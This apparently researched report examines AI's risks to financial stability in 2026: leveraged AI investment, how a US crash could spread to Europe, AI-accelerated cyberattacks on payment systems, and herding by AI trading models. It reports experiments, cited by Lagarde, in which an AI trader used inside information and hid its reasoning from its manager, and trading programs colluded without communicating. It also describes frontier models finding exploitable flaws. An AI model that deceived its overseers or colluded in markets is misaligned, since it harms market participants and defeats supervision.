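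Investors can also borrow to buy shares in companies that have no debt. Someone who puts in $50 and borrows another $50 loses the whole stake if the shares fall by half. Well before that, the lender will demand more cash or sell the shares, which pushes the price down further. The Bank of England saw this kind of borrowing increase significantly in the first half of 2026, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *BoE publishes latest Financial Stability Report* (2026). Greenwood and colleagues' business indicator counts the debts of ordinary companies but not those of investment funds, so it would miss much of this borrowing. The statement that "private debt growth is contained" can therefore be true even while share prices depend increasingly on borrowed money.

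### How companies have paid for the boom

The companies that spend most on AI are the hyperscalers, which own very large data centres and rent out computing power. For years they could pay for new buildings and chips from their own profits, which is one reason the boom at first looked safer than earlier ones. But the BIS put the five largest hyperscalers' AI spending in 2025 and 2026 at more than $1 trillion, as Fortune reported in June, and found that it was growing faster than their earnings and the cash left after other costs. Some were borrowing to make up the difference.

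Adrian (2026), the IMF's head of monetary and capital markets, estimated in *Artificial intelligence and Financial Stability* that the largest technology companies were raising about half the money for AI infrastructure in credit markets. He worried about how long the equipment would last. If a company borrows $10 billion for ten years to buy chips that are out of date after five, and repays the loan in equal parts, it still owes $5 billion when the chips are worth almost nothing. It has to repay that from other income, or borrow again to buy the next generation of chips while still paying for the last.

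By autumn the borrowing had grown further. The Bank of England estimated in November that hyperscalers' AI-related bond sales would more than double in 2026 to over $305 billion, about 8% of all bonds sold by companies with good credit ratings. The figures come from Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026), a Dow Jones account of the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026). They exclude bonds sold by chipmakers and separate data-centre operators.

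Even $305 billion is small compared with the red-zone threshold, since it is only about 1% of American GDP, which is roughly $30 trillion. For the United States to meet the debt condition, business debt would have to grow by about 9% of GDP, or $2.7 trillion, over three years, in addition to the growth needed to keep pace with the economy. Three years of hyperscaler bond sales at the 2026 level would supply about a third of that, or less if companies used some of the money to repay older bonds. AI borrowing could help the country meet the condition, but only if many other businesses were also borrowing heavily. Lagarde's concern about the "direction of travel" was reasonable, and Torbidoni reported that she returned to company debt at her September hearing. But the bond figures do not show that the debt condition in her statistic has since been met.

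#### Private credit

Some of the debt is owed to private credit funds rather than bondholders. These funds lend directly to companies, using money from pension funds, insurers and wealthy individuals instead of bank deposits. They disclose less than bond issuers, and their loans rarely change hands, so there is no market price to show when a borrower is in trouble. Aldasoro and colleagues at the BIS found that private credit was playing a rapidly growing role in financing AI.

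The ECB has compared the size of the private credit market with that of subprime mortgages, the loans to American home buyers with weak credit that helped cause the 2008 crisis. American private credit totaled about $1.4 trillion at the end of 2024, or 4.7% of GDP, according to Ara's *The ECB warns of the AI bubble*. Subprime mortgages totaled about $1.5 trillion in 2006, but the economy was much smaller then, so they made up 10.9% of GDP. Private credit was less than half as large relative to the economy, and only part of it went to AI. This is reassuring about direct losses but less so about the total damage, because much of the harm in 2008 came from banks that stopped lending to one another when they could not tell who held the bad loans.

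Private credit funds could also lose money if AI does well. They have lent to heavily indebted software companies, and the Financial Times' *ECB says private-credit fuelled AI boom poses risk to financial system* describes fears about whether those borrowers are sound. Adrian noted that investors had sold off software shares sharply, partly because AI might replace the companies' products. A fund that has lent to both a data centre and a software company is therefore less protected than it looks, because the data centre may struggle to repay if AI disappoints and the software company may struggle if it succeeds.

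#### Circular deals and market swings

Some of the money invested in AI companies returns to the investor as sales. For example, a chipmaker might invest $10 billion in an AI developer that spends the money on the chipmaker's products. The chipmaker reports $10 billion in sales and the developer has its chips, but no outside customer has yet paid for anything. Such a deal can make sense if the developer later earns enough from its users. If it doesn't, the chipmaker loses both its investment and a customer. An investor who owns shares in both companies, or a bank that has lent to both, is exposed to the same risk through each.

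The BIS's June 2026 press release, *Global economic pressure points call for policy discipline*, described AI financing as increasingly leveraged, with complex links inside the supply chain. The Bank of England's November assessment similarly found the financing opaque, more complex and more circular, making stress in one area more likely to spread to another, according to 信報財經新聞.

Adrian said that pressure on American share valuations was higher earlier in 2026 than it had been about 95% of the time in the past, but had eased to about the 80th percentile by the end of June. In August, Andersson and colleagues still found American valuations close to their historical peak. Shares then fell sharply before the Bank of England's November report because investors had begun to doubt AI companies' prospects. The Bank still judged that prices were too high on some measures and depended heavily on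 technology companies earning the profits that investors expected.

None of these falls had caused a financial crisis by early December. This is some evidence that the financial system is resilient, but a fall that leaves prices high is only a mild test.

### The case that this is not a bubble

Adrian made the best-argued case against alarm on 30 June, less than two weeks after Lagarde spoke in Venice. He told the ECB's annual forum in Sintra, Portugal, that the boom did not look like a classic bubble so far, because companies' earnings had kept beating expectations and investors were still telling good companies from bad. In a bubble, he would expect almost everything in a sector to go up, but chipmakers had soared while many software companies had slumped.

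The argument about earnings is a partly valid objection to the ECB economists' figures. They measured American valuations by dividing share prices by average inflation-adjusted earnings over the previous ten years. This smooths out good and bad years but is slow to reflect a genuine jump in profits. If a company earned $1 a share for nine years and $5 in the tenth, its ten-year average would be $1.40. A $70 share would look extremely expensive at 50 times average earnings, but fairly ordinary at 14 times current earnings.

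But current profits can also be misleading. A chipmaker's record earnings come largely from the hyperscalers' spending, which would stop if the boom ended. The $5 a share could then fall back to $1, making the $70 price 70 times a normal year's earnings. Whether the shares are expensive depends on how long customers keep buying, which can't be determined from past profits.

Adrian's point about software shares is weaker than it seems. Investors who sell software companies because they expect AI to replace them are betting on AI, just like those who buy chipmakers. Investors who make these choices are using some judgement, but they could still be wrong about AI's future profits.

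He did not claim the danger was over. He said the main question was whether profits would last, and gave two reasons to doubt it. AI developers compete fiercely with one another and with models that anyone can download and run, which limits what they can charge. Andrew Bailey, governor of the Bank of England, took a similarly mixed view in November. He warned of trouble if investors had overestimated the returns or if profits came late, but he also credited AI investment with helping the British economy, according to EconoTimes' *BoE's Bailey says AI investment poses risks to financial stability* (2026).

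Lenders seem less excited about AI than shareholders. Aldasoro and colleagues judged the risks to financial stability "moderate", but noted that share prices had run far ahead of prices in debt markets. They saw this as a sign of how much depended on AI companies meeting high expectations. Both groups could be right, because a shareholder's possible gains have no limit, while a lender gets back only the loan and the interest. A small chance of enormous success can therefore raise a share price a lot without making a loan any safer. High share prices are a poor reason to lend because they do not prove that a borrower is sound.

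Adrian and the ECB economists disagree about whether prices still reflect profits, but both think that a large fall is possible and that debt would make it worse. The productivity gains that would justify the spending are still uncertain and uneven across industries and countries, according to *AI and the global economy* (2026), a BIS bulletin published in July.

### How a US crash would reach Europe

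Europe has fewer highly valued technology companies, so a crash is less likely to start there. Andersson and colleagues found that older industries dominate euro area stock markets and that share prices there are considerably lower relative to earnings. Lagarde nonetheless said that the effects of a collapse "would not stop at the shores of the Atlantic", according to Il Sole 24 Ore. Savings are the most obvious way a collapse could spread to Europe.

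Euro area households have about €440 billion in American technology shares, mostly through investment funds. Many of these funds track global indices, and Andersson and colleagues suspect that investors may not realise how much of their money is in a few American companies. If those shares fell by half, households would lose €220 billion, an average of a little over €600 per person. Someone with most of a pension in a global fund could lose thousands, while people with no investments would lose nothing directly.

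The funds could then spread the losses. When investors ask for their money back, a fund usually raises the cash by selling whatever is easiest to sell, which may include good European shares and bonds that have nothing to do with AI. If the withdrawals continue, it has to sell assets that few people want, at low prices. Those sales reduce the value of every other fund that holds the same assets, and more investors ask for their money back. An American technology crash could therefore make a German engineering firm pay more to borrow in the bond market, even if its business had not changed.

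Pension funds and insurers are more exposed to private credit than banks are. The ECB modelled stress in that market in its May 2026 review. According to the Financial Times, it estimated that euro area pension funds would lose 5% to 6% of their total assets and insurers about 4%. People might feel these losses years later, through smaller pensions or higher contributions. Banks would lose at most 1.3% of their equity capital. They have lent fairly little to private credit funds, and the funds must repay them before paying other investors.

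This is the strongest evidence against the idea that an AI crash would repeat 2008 in Europe. A bank with €5 of equity for every €100 of loans would lose less than 7 cents of that equity in the ECB's scenario, too little to force a large cut in lending. However, the estimate covers only one source of stress. In a wider crash, some companies would fail as their customers cut back, and banks would also lose money on their own bonds and shares. At a June seminar summarised by SAFE (2026), a financial research institute in Frankfurt, ECB economist Glenn Schepens described direct exposure to private credit as limited but warned that trouble could spread through broader markets.

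Past crises also suggest that a country can be at risk even when its own figures look safe. Germany was nowhere near either red zone in 2007, but Greenwood and colleagues found that 33% of the countries in their sample were in the business red zone that year and 36% were in the household one. Taking this into account, they estimated Germany's risk of a crisis within three years at 37%, and the crisis came in 2008. So Europe's modest technology sector and contained debt would not protect it from a severe American crisis, though an American crash that stayed in the stock market would probably do it much less harm.

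A crash would put jobs at risk even without a banking crisis. American households hold much more of their wealth in shares than they used to, and the BIS found that the value of those shares relative to income had more than doubled since 2010. Hernández de Cos warned that a large fall in share prices would therefore cut consumer spending more sharply than in the past. European exporters would sell less to the United States, while worried households in Europe would put off large purchases and firms would delay hiring. A bad recession would be enough to set off the sequence Lagarde predicted, of more expensive loans, weaker confidence and lost jobs. Such a recession is more likely than a systemic crisis and would destroy fewer jobs.

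Governments and central banks would try to break that sequence, but they have less room to act than they did after the dot-com crash. The US Federal Reserve cut its interest rate from 6.5% to 1.75% in 2001. Andersson and colleagues see markedly less scope now for such cuts or for extra public spending. The war in the Middle East has made the problem worse by disrupting oil supplies. Hernández de Cos said world inflation had risen by about a percentage point between the start of the war and June. Cutting rates while prices are rising quickly may make inflation worse. The ECB warned in May that higher financing costs could also leave borrowers struggling to pay their debts. Public debt in many countries was close to its highest level since the Second World War.

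Europe's room to respond to a crash could matter more to it than how far American shares fall, since Romer and Romer found that crises do far more damage where neither the central bank nor the government has room to respond.

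## How a cyberattack using AI could become a financial crisis

AI could also cause a financial crisis by helping someone attack the computers that banks use to move money and record who owns it. This could happen even if AI companies earned as much as their investors hope. It could happen much faster than a boom collapses, because a bank whose computers fail in the morning may miss its payments by the afternoon.

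To cause a financial crisis, attackers would need to find a software flaw that firms had not yet repaired, then use it to disable a large bank or a supplier that many banks share, or to corrupt its records. Payments would stop or become unreliable. Banks waiting for that money would run short of cash and might hold back their own payments. Customers and lenders would then lose confidence in banks that nobody had attacked. AI mostly affects how attackers find and use the flaw, while how the damage spreads depends on how the financial system works.

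### How AI speeds up the search for flaws

Large programs almost always contain mistakes, and some of these let an outsider steal data or take control. Finding a serious one used to take a skilled specialist a long time. A researcher who found one customarily told the software's maker privately and often gave it up to 90 days to prepare a repair, or "patch", before telling the public. Attackers then needed more time to turn the flaw into a working attack on a particular company. Banks relied on these delays, repairing the most dangerous flaws first and leaving the rest for later.

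The ESRB's *Addressing frontier AI models with cyber capabilities from a financial stability perspective* (July 2026) says AI is removing the delays that slow cyberattacks. Frontier models can find flaws that specialists have missed for years and combine several minor ones into a serious weakness. They can also cut the time between the first attack on a flaw and widespread automated attacks from weeks to hours. Even a patch can help attackers, because it shows them where the flaw was while some firms have yet to install it.

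Suppose a bank can safely repair 20 serious flaws a month. If AI raises the number it learns of from 20 a month to 60, the bank falls behind by 40 a month. After half a year it has 240 serious flaws that it knows about and has not fixed, and attackers need only one that works. The bank can't simply work faster, because it has to test each patch to make sure it doesn't break the payment system. Banks also run old systems whose designers gave little thought to security, and they depend on suppliers and open-source projects that may be slow to repair their own software.

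AI also makes attacks cheaper. The ESRB expects that groups that once lacked the skill or money for an advanced attack will be able to attempt one on a fairly low budget. Until now, financial stability has depended partly on serious attacks being rare and seldom happening at the same time.

Banks use many of the same cloud services, security products and open-source components, so one flaw can expose many banks. Their suppliers have suppliers of their own, so a bank and its supervisor may not know that the bank depends on a small piece of software from a company three steps down the supply chain.

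### When a cyber incident becomes systemic

Attacks on banks are common, but very few threaten anyone except the bank and its customers. The ESRB (2020) developed a four-stage model to explain which attacks could threaten others. The stages are context, shock, amplification and systemic event, and *The making of a cyber crash* (Ros, 2020) sets them out at length. In the definitions given in Finadium's *ESRB*, the context is the circumstances in which an incident arises, and the shock is the technical and business harm when it begins. Amplification is everything that then spreads or worsens the harm. The incident becomes systemic when the financial system can no longer absorb it.

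For example, the context might be a payment company that serves 50 banks and has a flaw it has not repaired. The shock is an attack that takes the company offline, so cards stop working in shops. If the company is running again by evening, the incident probably ends there. Amplification may begin if nobody can say when it will be back. Shops can't pay their suppliers, customers queue for cash, and other banks stop sending money to those 50 banks because they fear it will get stuck. The system reaches the last stage if sound firms can no longer pay their staff or borrow.

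Whether a cyberattack becomes a financial crisis depends on the state of the financial system as well as on the attack. Banks with plenty of cash and capital might absorb a shock in a calm year that would overwhelm them during a market crash, and an attacker can choose when to strike. According to ESRB slides from 2024, most cyber incidents do not threaten financial stability, but any type of incident could.

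The effect of an attack also depends on the kind of damage it does. If thieves copy a bank's customer data, the bank faces claims and embarrassment but can still make payments. If an attack shuts down its computers, payments stop until it restarts them. Corrupted records are potentially the worst case, because a bank can have working computers and still not know what it owes. If a customer had €5,000 yesterday and the screen now shows €500, the bank has to find out which figure is right before it can safely pay out. With millions of accounts in doubt, it would have to rebuild its records by comparing them with those of other banks. Finextra's *ESRB warns cyber threats pose systemic risk* reports that the ESRB's example of a shock large enough to threaten the system was the apparently permanent loss or alteration of account balances at one or more institutions.

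Governments and regulators can make things worse if they don't coordinate. One authority might tell the public that a bank is safe while another cuts it off from a payment system. The ESRB warned in 2022 that such uncoordinated responses could erode confidence and amplify the original shock.

### A simulated attack on US payments

Eisenbach, Kovner and Lee (2020) of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York estimated how far the failure of one bank would spread in *Cyber Risk and the U.S. Financial System*. They used 2018 payment records from Fedwire, the system American banks use to send one another large sums. Fedwire carried about $2.8 trillion on an average day, and five banks sent close to half of that.

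Banks pay each other on Fedwire with reserves, the money they hold in accounts at the central bank. In the study's central case, an attack stops one of the five most active banks from sending payments for a whole day. Its reserves build up because Fedwire still credits its account as soon as another bank sends a payment, even if the attacked bank's computers are down. Eisenbach and colleagues assumed that every other bank made the same payments it had actually made that day, and calculated how much each would have had left in reserves that evening.

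They counted a bank as impaired if its reserves ended the day more than two standard deviations below its average for the previous 30 days. The standard deviation measures how much the balance usually varies. Suppose a bank normally ends the day with $10 billion and has a standard deviation of $1 billion, so its threshold is $8 billion. If it was on course to finish with $10 billion, but $3 billion of that was due from the attacked bank, it finishes with $7 billion and counts as impaired. The missing $3 billion is stuck in the attacked bank's account.

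On average, an attack on one of the five impaired 6% of banks, which held 38% of all bank assets, excluding those of the attacked bank. Most of the harm fell on large banks because they send so much money to one another. On these averages, an impaired bank was almost ten times as large as an unaffected one. *Cyber risk and the US financial system* (Eisenbach, Kovner and Lee, 2022), the version published in an academic journal, put the average impairment at 31% of the network.

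A bank can be impaired without having failed, and the one in the example still has $7 billion and may be sound. But banks usually keep their evening balance within about half a standard deviation of its average, so such a large drop would alarm the bank's cash managers. They might hold back payments until they knew what had happened.

When the simulation let banks hold on to their money, the impact on the system grew by only about 1%. A bank that does this protects itself but leaves others short, and the two effects partly cancel out. The value of payments that never went through changed more. It could exceed 2.5 times one day's American GDP, or roughly $140 billion. Because banks move far more money than the economy produces, that is about 5% of what Fedwire carries on an average day. The missing payments could still include wages, house purchases and money that other firms were relying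 on.

Eisenbach and colleagues also varied the attack:

| Type of attack | Estimated result |
|---|---|
| On a day of the year known for heavy payments | 11% more impact than on an average day |
| On a day when the target bank has large payments to make | 25% more |
| On the worst possible day | 63% more |
| On a supplier with several large and medium-sized banks as clients | Banks with 60% of all assets impaired |
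| On one of the five most active banks, lasting five days | Average shortfall of cash grows from $122 billion on day one to $1 trillion |

The timing figures show how much an attacker could gain by spending months unnoticed inside a bank's systems to learn when its largest payments are due. The supplier figure probably includes the supplier's own clients, so it isn't directly comparable with the 38%, but it shows why a shared supplier can be a more damaging target than any single bank. By the fifth day of a long attack, the shortfall would equal about half of the reserves American banks held in 2018.

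A disruption could also start at small banks. On 9% of days, a group of American banks with less than $10 billion in assets each could have impaired at least one of the largest banks by failing to pay. Adding the branches of foreign banks of that size raised the figure to 72%. Supervisors who concentrate on the largest banks could therefore miss this danger to them.

The central case probably overstates the damage in some ways, because other banks would presumably stop paying a bank they knew was under attack, and the attacked bank might manage to send its most urgent payments. But the simulation left out the effects on many smaller institutions, such as credit unions. It also models the United States in 2018, not the euro area, and does not estimate how likely a successful attack is. AI would change that likelihood, and the chance of several attacks at once, more than it would change the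 consequences of an attack.

#### From a shortage of cash to a loss of confidence

A shortage of reserves is the part of this problem that central banks are best equipped to solve, because they can create more and lend them. They can also relax the rules on how much cash banks must hold. But a central bank can't tell a commercial bank which of its records are correct. Eisenbach and colleagues suggest that the authorities might have to close banks temporarily to give them time to repair their systems. The closures would also stop people from using their money.

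It is less clear that customers would rush to withdraw their deposits. In an ordinary bank run, people hurry because those who withdraw late may not get paid. If an attack prevents a bank from paying anyone, customers gain nothing by hurrying. The danger of a run is greater at banks that are still working, where customers can withdraw their money and may suspect the same flaw. In one of the ESRB's hypothetical scenarios, depositors move their money from small banks to large ones after a series of attacks, even though most of the attacked banks have lost little.

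The shortage could also become a real loss if damaged records meant that some payments never arrived. For the worst-affected 5% of impaired banks, the missing money would equal at least 37% of their core capital. Lenders who didn't know which banks these were would have reason to avoid them all, much as they did in 2008.

### What changed in 2026

These studies came before AI could carry out much of an attack by itself. In spring 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos and OpenAI announced GPT-5.5-Cyber, models that could find unknown flaws and work out how to exploit them. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tests advanced models with a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a person an estimated 20 hours. Models released at the end of 2025 completed about 11 steps (34%) on average. The newest models could complete all 32, according to the ESRB.

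This was a simulation, and the ESRB acknowledged that data from real use were limited, though consistent with the simulation's results. It also noted that developers had trained these models to write good code, not to find weaknesses in it. A model trained to find weaknesses might be even better at it, and the ESRB expected others to reach the same level soon. Anthropic introduced a newer version, Claude Mythos 5.2, in November.

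Neither company released its model to the general public at first. Anthropic gave Mythos to selected technology companies, banks and governments through a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could find and repair flaws before attackers had similar tools. Anthropic later suspended access for all customers, citing American export controls, which effectively halted the programme. This was probably the suspension Lagarde mentioned in Venice. It showed that a government can cut off defenders' access to a model, and restricted release helps only while they have that access.

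On 10 June, Georgieva warned that such models could destroy the financial system if the technology fell into the wrong hands (24hod.sk, *Umelá inteligencia môže v nesprávnych rukách zničiť finančný systém, varuje MMF*, 2026). She called Mythos "just the beginning" (Stan, *IMF chief warns advanced AI models like Mythos*, 2026). She asked for urgent international cooperation on cybersecurity and pointed out that repairing flaws costs money, which indebted countries may not have.

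The word "destroy" goes well beyond the evidence. Even the five-day attack in the American study leaves banks short of cash that a central bank could lend them. Georgieva (2026) was more careful in October, writing in *The World Can't Afford to Get AI Wrong* that a major attack on payments, trading or access to deposits could cause immediate losses, and that a failure at a critical point could grow into a wider loss of confidence. She also warned that an alarming incident with a frontier model could hurt confidence in AI and raise the risks to financial stability. A cyberattack might therefore help set off the crash in AI shares that investors already fear, leaving banks to deal with both at once.

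Lagarde gave the threat more prominence on 20 November, when she told the European Banking Congress in Frankfurt that the worry keeping her awake was "AI applied together with cyber threat". EconoTimes' *Lagarde Says AI-Amplified Cyber Threat Is Her Biggest Concern for Finance* (2026) took the quotation from Reuters. She described attackers as anonymous, hard to trace and often funded by "toxic states" that want to disrupt the world. The Reuters report, as it appears in Asharq Al-Awsat's *ECB's Lagarde* (2026), says AI-assisted cyber threats "may be" the greatest immediate challenge for finance. "Immediate" matters because an attack could come on any day, while a credit boom takes years to become dangerous. Lagarde was ranking her worries and did not estimate how likely a crisis was.

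She also said policymakers had not paid the threat enough attention, according to Folha de S.Paulo's *Lagarde, do BCE, diz que ameaças cibernéticas ampliadas pela IA* (2026). This criticism seems to apply more to governments than to her own supervisors, who had sent bank chief executives their expectations in July, according to *Frontier AI Models Could Strain Cyber Resilience in the Financial System* by Malta's financial regulator, the MFSA. The ECB's November *Financial Stability Review* gave reasons for her concern. EconoTimes reports that it described cheap autonomous tools that make attacks easier to launch, while banks must pay for expensive frontier models and take longer to make decisions under regulation.

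### The outages of November 2026

Lagarde spoke days after a series of technology failures in the United States had made many people suspect a cyberattack. The failures disrupted air travel, email and hotel reservations, and slowed classified communications at the National Security Agency. On 16 November, JPMorganChase, the largest American bank, said that a software bug in its systems had delayed online transactions at several major banks. ABC News' *JPMorganChase, Mastercard, Visa report cyberattack on third-party service providers* (2026) reported that senior officials saw no evidence that attacks had caused the outages.

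Cyberattacks in the same week did much less damage. JPMorganChase, Visa and Mastercard each disclosed a breach at an outside supplier. By the companies' accounts, the intruders reached customer names and email addresses at most, and payments continued normally. An ordinary bug caused JPMorganChase's outage, and the bank found no connection between the outage and the breach.

AI may still have played an indirect part in the outages. The Associated Press reported that organisations were racing to patch flaws that AI had found, and that the US director of national intelligence blamed the NSA's trouble on such patching. The ESRB had warned of this in July, because firms that patch quickly and often have less time to test. It cited the faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike in July 2024, which was not an attack either and by some estimates cost the 500 largest American companies more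 than $5 billion. When AI finds a flaw in a bank's software, the bank therefore has to choose between leaving the flaw open and quickly installing a patch that might stop its payments.

### Reasons to doubt that an attack would cause a crisis

No cyberattack has yet caused a systemic financial crisis. The ESRB said so in 2024, and no recorded attack since then has caused one. In 2016, thieves used fraudulent messages to move over $100 million out of the Bangladeshi central bank's account in New York. The theft was enormous, but it equaled only about one dollar in every 28,000 that Fedwire carried on an average day in 2018. In March 2020, attackers hit Finastra, which provides payment services to banks, and the company disconnected its servers. Some customers lost access to payments for a time, but the wider system absorbed the disruption, as it had absorbed the 2016 theft.

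Most attackers also have little reason to want a crisis. Criminals seeking money were behind 67% of malicious breaches with a known source, according to IBM figures for 2020 cited by Eisenbach and colleagues. Thieves need a working payment system to move what they steal. A hostile government might want disruption for its own sake, but it would risk retaliation and could lose money if the crisis spread.

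Many things would have to go wrong for the ESRB's most severe scenario to happen. A hostile state obtains a frontier model, and intelligence services detect this but expect it to attack industries other than finance. The state breaks into Europe's core payment and settlement systems, and European institutions have no comparable model to defend themselves with. Their backup arrangements then fail, and a disinformation campaign adds to the panic. The ESRB offered the scenario only as an illustration and did not estimate its probability.

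Defenders can use the same AI as attackers, and in some ways they have an advantage. A software company can search its own code before selling it, and one good patch protects every customer that installs it. The ESRB expects AI to help defence more than attack in the long run, as earlier technologies did. But in the short to medium term, AI gives attackers a "decisive" advantage, because they can adopt new tools at once while banks have to test, get approval and wait for suppliers.

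Past incidents show that banks and central banks can cope with the failure of one institution or supplier, and AI does not make central bank lending less effective. These incidents are a much weaker guide to how often attacks will succeed, because until 2026 the most difficult attacks needed scarce experts. If AI lets attackers disable several large institutions in the same week, the authorities will face a problem they did not face in any past incident.

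## AI trading and lending decisions that move markets together

AI could also destabilise the financial system without an attack or a fall in AI shares. Banks and funds increasingly use it in their ordinary work. If many of their systems make the same decision at once, they could drive down prices or cut off credit, even though each firm acted sensibly. This is one way AI could reshape finance "from within", as Lagarde put it in Venice.

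Markets depend on disagreement. Someone who sells a share at €100 needs a buyer who thinks it is worth at least €100. When almost everyone wants to sell, the price has to fall until somebody who had no plans to buy decides to do so. Because similar AI models react alike to the same news, they might cause herding, in which many market participants make the same trades at the same time. Trading algorithms might also learn to keep prices distorted because it is profitable. AI agents, which pursue a goal with little human input, might sell so quickly that nobody can intervene.

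### Lagarde's speech of 1 October 2026

Lagarde returned to these dangers on 1 October 2026, when she opened the ESRB's tenth annual conference in Frankfurt with a speech titled *Where AI risks meet*. According to Anadolu Ajansı, she quoted Stephen Hawking's remark that the future is a race between the growing power of technology and our wisdom in using it. She then discussed the three areas of risk: financial markets, cyber resilience and geopolitics.

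Lagarde said that most uses still gave AI little freedom, but that AI agents were beginning to make more of their own decisions in areas such as trading strategies (The Brussels Times, *Europe's banks bet on AI, but regulators warn of mounting risks*, 2026). She warned that agents acting without human oversight could amplify a shock and distort or manipulate prices. In one experiment she described, an AI model acting as a trader used inside information and then hid its reasoning from its manager. In another, trading programs learned to collude without communicating.

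She repeated the ESRB's July findings about how much AI could speed up cyberattacks. On geopolitics, she pointed out that most frontier models come from the United States and China, and that export controls could cut Europe off from them. After the June suspension, customers regained access to one of the two affected models within weeks, but only organisations vetted by the American administration could use the other.

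Lagarde called the EU's AI Act an important step but said that dealing with ever more powerful models would take global cooperation. The United States and the Soviet Union had agreed to limit their nuclear capabilities while they were still rivals. She said it would be short-sighted for the United States to treat a global agreement as something that would only slow it down.

Lagarde said almost 90% of significant banks were already using generative AI, but that figure counts any use, from summarising contracts to approving loans. ECB Banking Supervision said in February 2026 that banks were using the technology mainly for computer operations such as coding, for legal and document work, and in tools that help customers and staff.

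A more direct measure of the risk in the speech comes from a 2026 survey, in which 5% of asset managers said they gave AI autonomous or semi-autonomous authority over investment recommendations or trades. In *Agents of change*, a speech she gave as a deputy governor of the Bank of England, Breeden (2026) likewise said that trading firms mostly used autonomous AI for lower-risk work such as research. But she thought this could change quickly. The Brussels Times cites a survey in which seven in ten EU securities firms expected to invest more in AI.

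Older kinds of AI are much more common in trading than AI agents. *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence* (Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that algorithms using machine learning account for 60% to 70% of share trading in the United States and other large markets. Most of these programs have a narrower task than an agent that reads the news and chooses its own strategy. The dangers from agents are mostly in the future, but if learning algorithms can distort prices, they could already be doing so.

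### How shared models could force prices down

Suppose ten funds each own a million shares in the same company, and the shares trade at €100. Each fund's model has a loss limit, a price at which the fund must sell half its shares. Each sale of 500,000 shares lowers the price by €2. Then bad news about the company lowers the price to €95.

If all ten funds use the same model, with a limit of €95, they all sell and push the price down by another €20, to €75. If they use different models, with limits at €95, €92, €89 and so on, down to €68, only the first fund sells. Its sale takes the price to €93, which is above the next limit, so the selling stops. With the same news and the same shares, the price falls by 7% instead of 25%.

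Using different models no longer protects the market when buyers are scarce. If each sale lowers the price by €4, the first fund's sale takes it to €91. This triggers the second fund's sale, which takes the price to €87 and triggers the third, and so on until all ten have sold.

| | Each sale moves the price by €2 | Each sale moves the price by €4 |
|---|---|---|
| Ten funds with the same limit | All ten sell, price falls to €75 | All ten sell, price falls to €55 |
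| Ten funds with limits €3 apart | One sells, price falls to €93 | All ten sell, price falls to €55 |

One fund's sale triggers the next when it lowers the price by €3, the gap between their limits. Variety among models therefore helps most in large, busy markets and may not help at all in a panic. The example leaves out bargain hunters, who would normally start buying well before the price fell to €55. They could stop the fall, unless they use similar models that also lead them not to buy.

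Lending decisions can move together in the same way. Suppose each of five banks has a 20% chance of refusing a loan to a firm that would have repaid it. All five will refuse the firm about once in 3,000 cases if they judge independently, but once in five if they all use the same model. The shared model might still make fewer mistakes than the banks' loan officers, which would give each bank a reason to buy it.

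In a recession, a model trained on good years might treat a temporary drop in sales as a sign that a firm was about to fail. If every bank used the same model, the firm could lose credit at all of them at once. A shared model could also be too generous during a boom and leave the banks with similar bad loans. Adrian told the Sintra forum that the central question about AI in lending was how it would perform in a downturn. Banks mostly described it to him as helping loan officers, but he expected that it could come to make more of the decisions itself. If it did, supervisors might struggle to find out why a model had approved or refused a loan.

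### What experiments show about herding

Nobody has yet seen a market in which AI agents do most of the trading, so the evidence comes from simulations. Some of it is reassuring. In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (2025), Hansen and Lee of the US Federal Reserve studied one cause of herding, the temptation to ignore one's own information and copy other traders. They gave language models a test that the economists Cipriani and Guarino had earlier given to 32 finance professionals in London.

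In the test, an asset is worth either 0 or 100, with equal probability. Eight traders each get a private hint that is right 70% of the time, and can see the earlier trades. The price starts at 50, rises after a purchase and falls after a sale. In the first version, traders do best by following their own hints, because the price already reflects what the earlier trades revealed. For example, the price is 70 after one purchase. A trader whose hint points to 0 should then value the asset at 50 and sell.

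In the second version, traders can profit by copying others. The market maker, who sets the price, does not know whether anything has happened to the asset, so he or she raises the price slowly. After two purchases, Hansen and Lee's formulas give a price of about 58, while a trader with a bad hint should still value the asset at about 69. That trader would make money on average by ignoring the hint and buying.

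The four models in the study followed their hints in 61% to 97% of decisions, depending on the set-up, compared with 46% to 51% for the professionals. They traded without regard to their hints in at most 9% of decisions, while the professionals did so in about 20%. When the models ignored their hints, they tended to trade against the crowd. If investors took more advice from such models, bubbles caused by traders copying each other might become rarer.

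The models copied other traders too little, though, and missed profits they could have made by learning from them. When Hansen and Lee told the models when copying would be profitable, they copied more, though still sparingly. Investment firms would presumably tune their models for profit, so this result may be a better guide to real trading. The models also shared human associations with color, and very few of their decisions were rational when the researchers used red for good news and green for bad.

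*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that when traders copy each other, extreme losses get worse whether or not the copying is profitable, because the traders move together. Hansen and Lee gave each trader a separate hint and deliberately left out the danger that many firms might use the same model to read the same news.

#### When every model reads the same news

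Ross, So and colleagues (2026) tested that danger in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* by giving seven language models 64 market scenarios and measuring how each model traded. They then subtracted from each trade the part that responded to the gap between the price and the asset's true value. The remaining parts were correlated across models, more strongly between more capable models, so they would not cancel out as unrelated trades mostly would.

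A formula shows why adding more models does not solve this. Let σ² be the variance of the remaining part of one model's trades, which measures how widely it scatters. Let ρ be the average correlation between models. The variance of the average across N models is then

(1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ²

The first term shrinks towards zero as N grows, but the second stays the same. In the experiment, the variance for a single model was 0.021 and the second term was 0.010, so even an unlimited number of models would remove only about half of the variance.

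Whether two models came from the same developer made no significant difference. This suggests that funds would not become much more independent by buying from different AI companies. The evidence is thin, however, because the 21 pairs compared came from only seven models, each of which appeared in six pairs.

Ross and colleagues then simulated a market over 100 rounds, with a share whose true value jumped from 100 to 120 and later dropped to 90. As language models replaced traders who bought and sold at random, the price followed the true value more closely. In a market with only language models, the price differed from the true value by an average of 1.3 to 2.1, depending on the model. Models that produce similar estimates of value can therefore make a market steadier, as long as those estimates are correct.

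In another version, every model also received eight comments per round, all claiming the stated value was 25% to 30% too high. With only language models trading, the average gap was five to seven times as large as with only random traders. When the true value jumped, the models often sold instead of buying. Claude Sonnet 4.6 traded in the right direction only 42% of the time.

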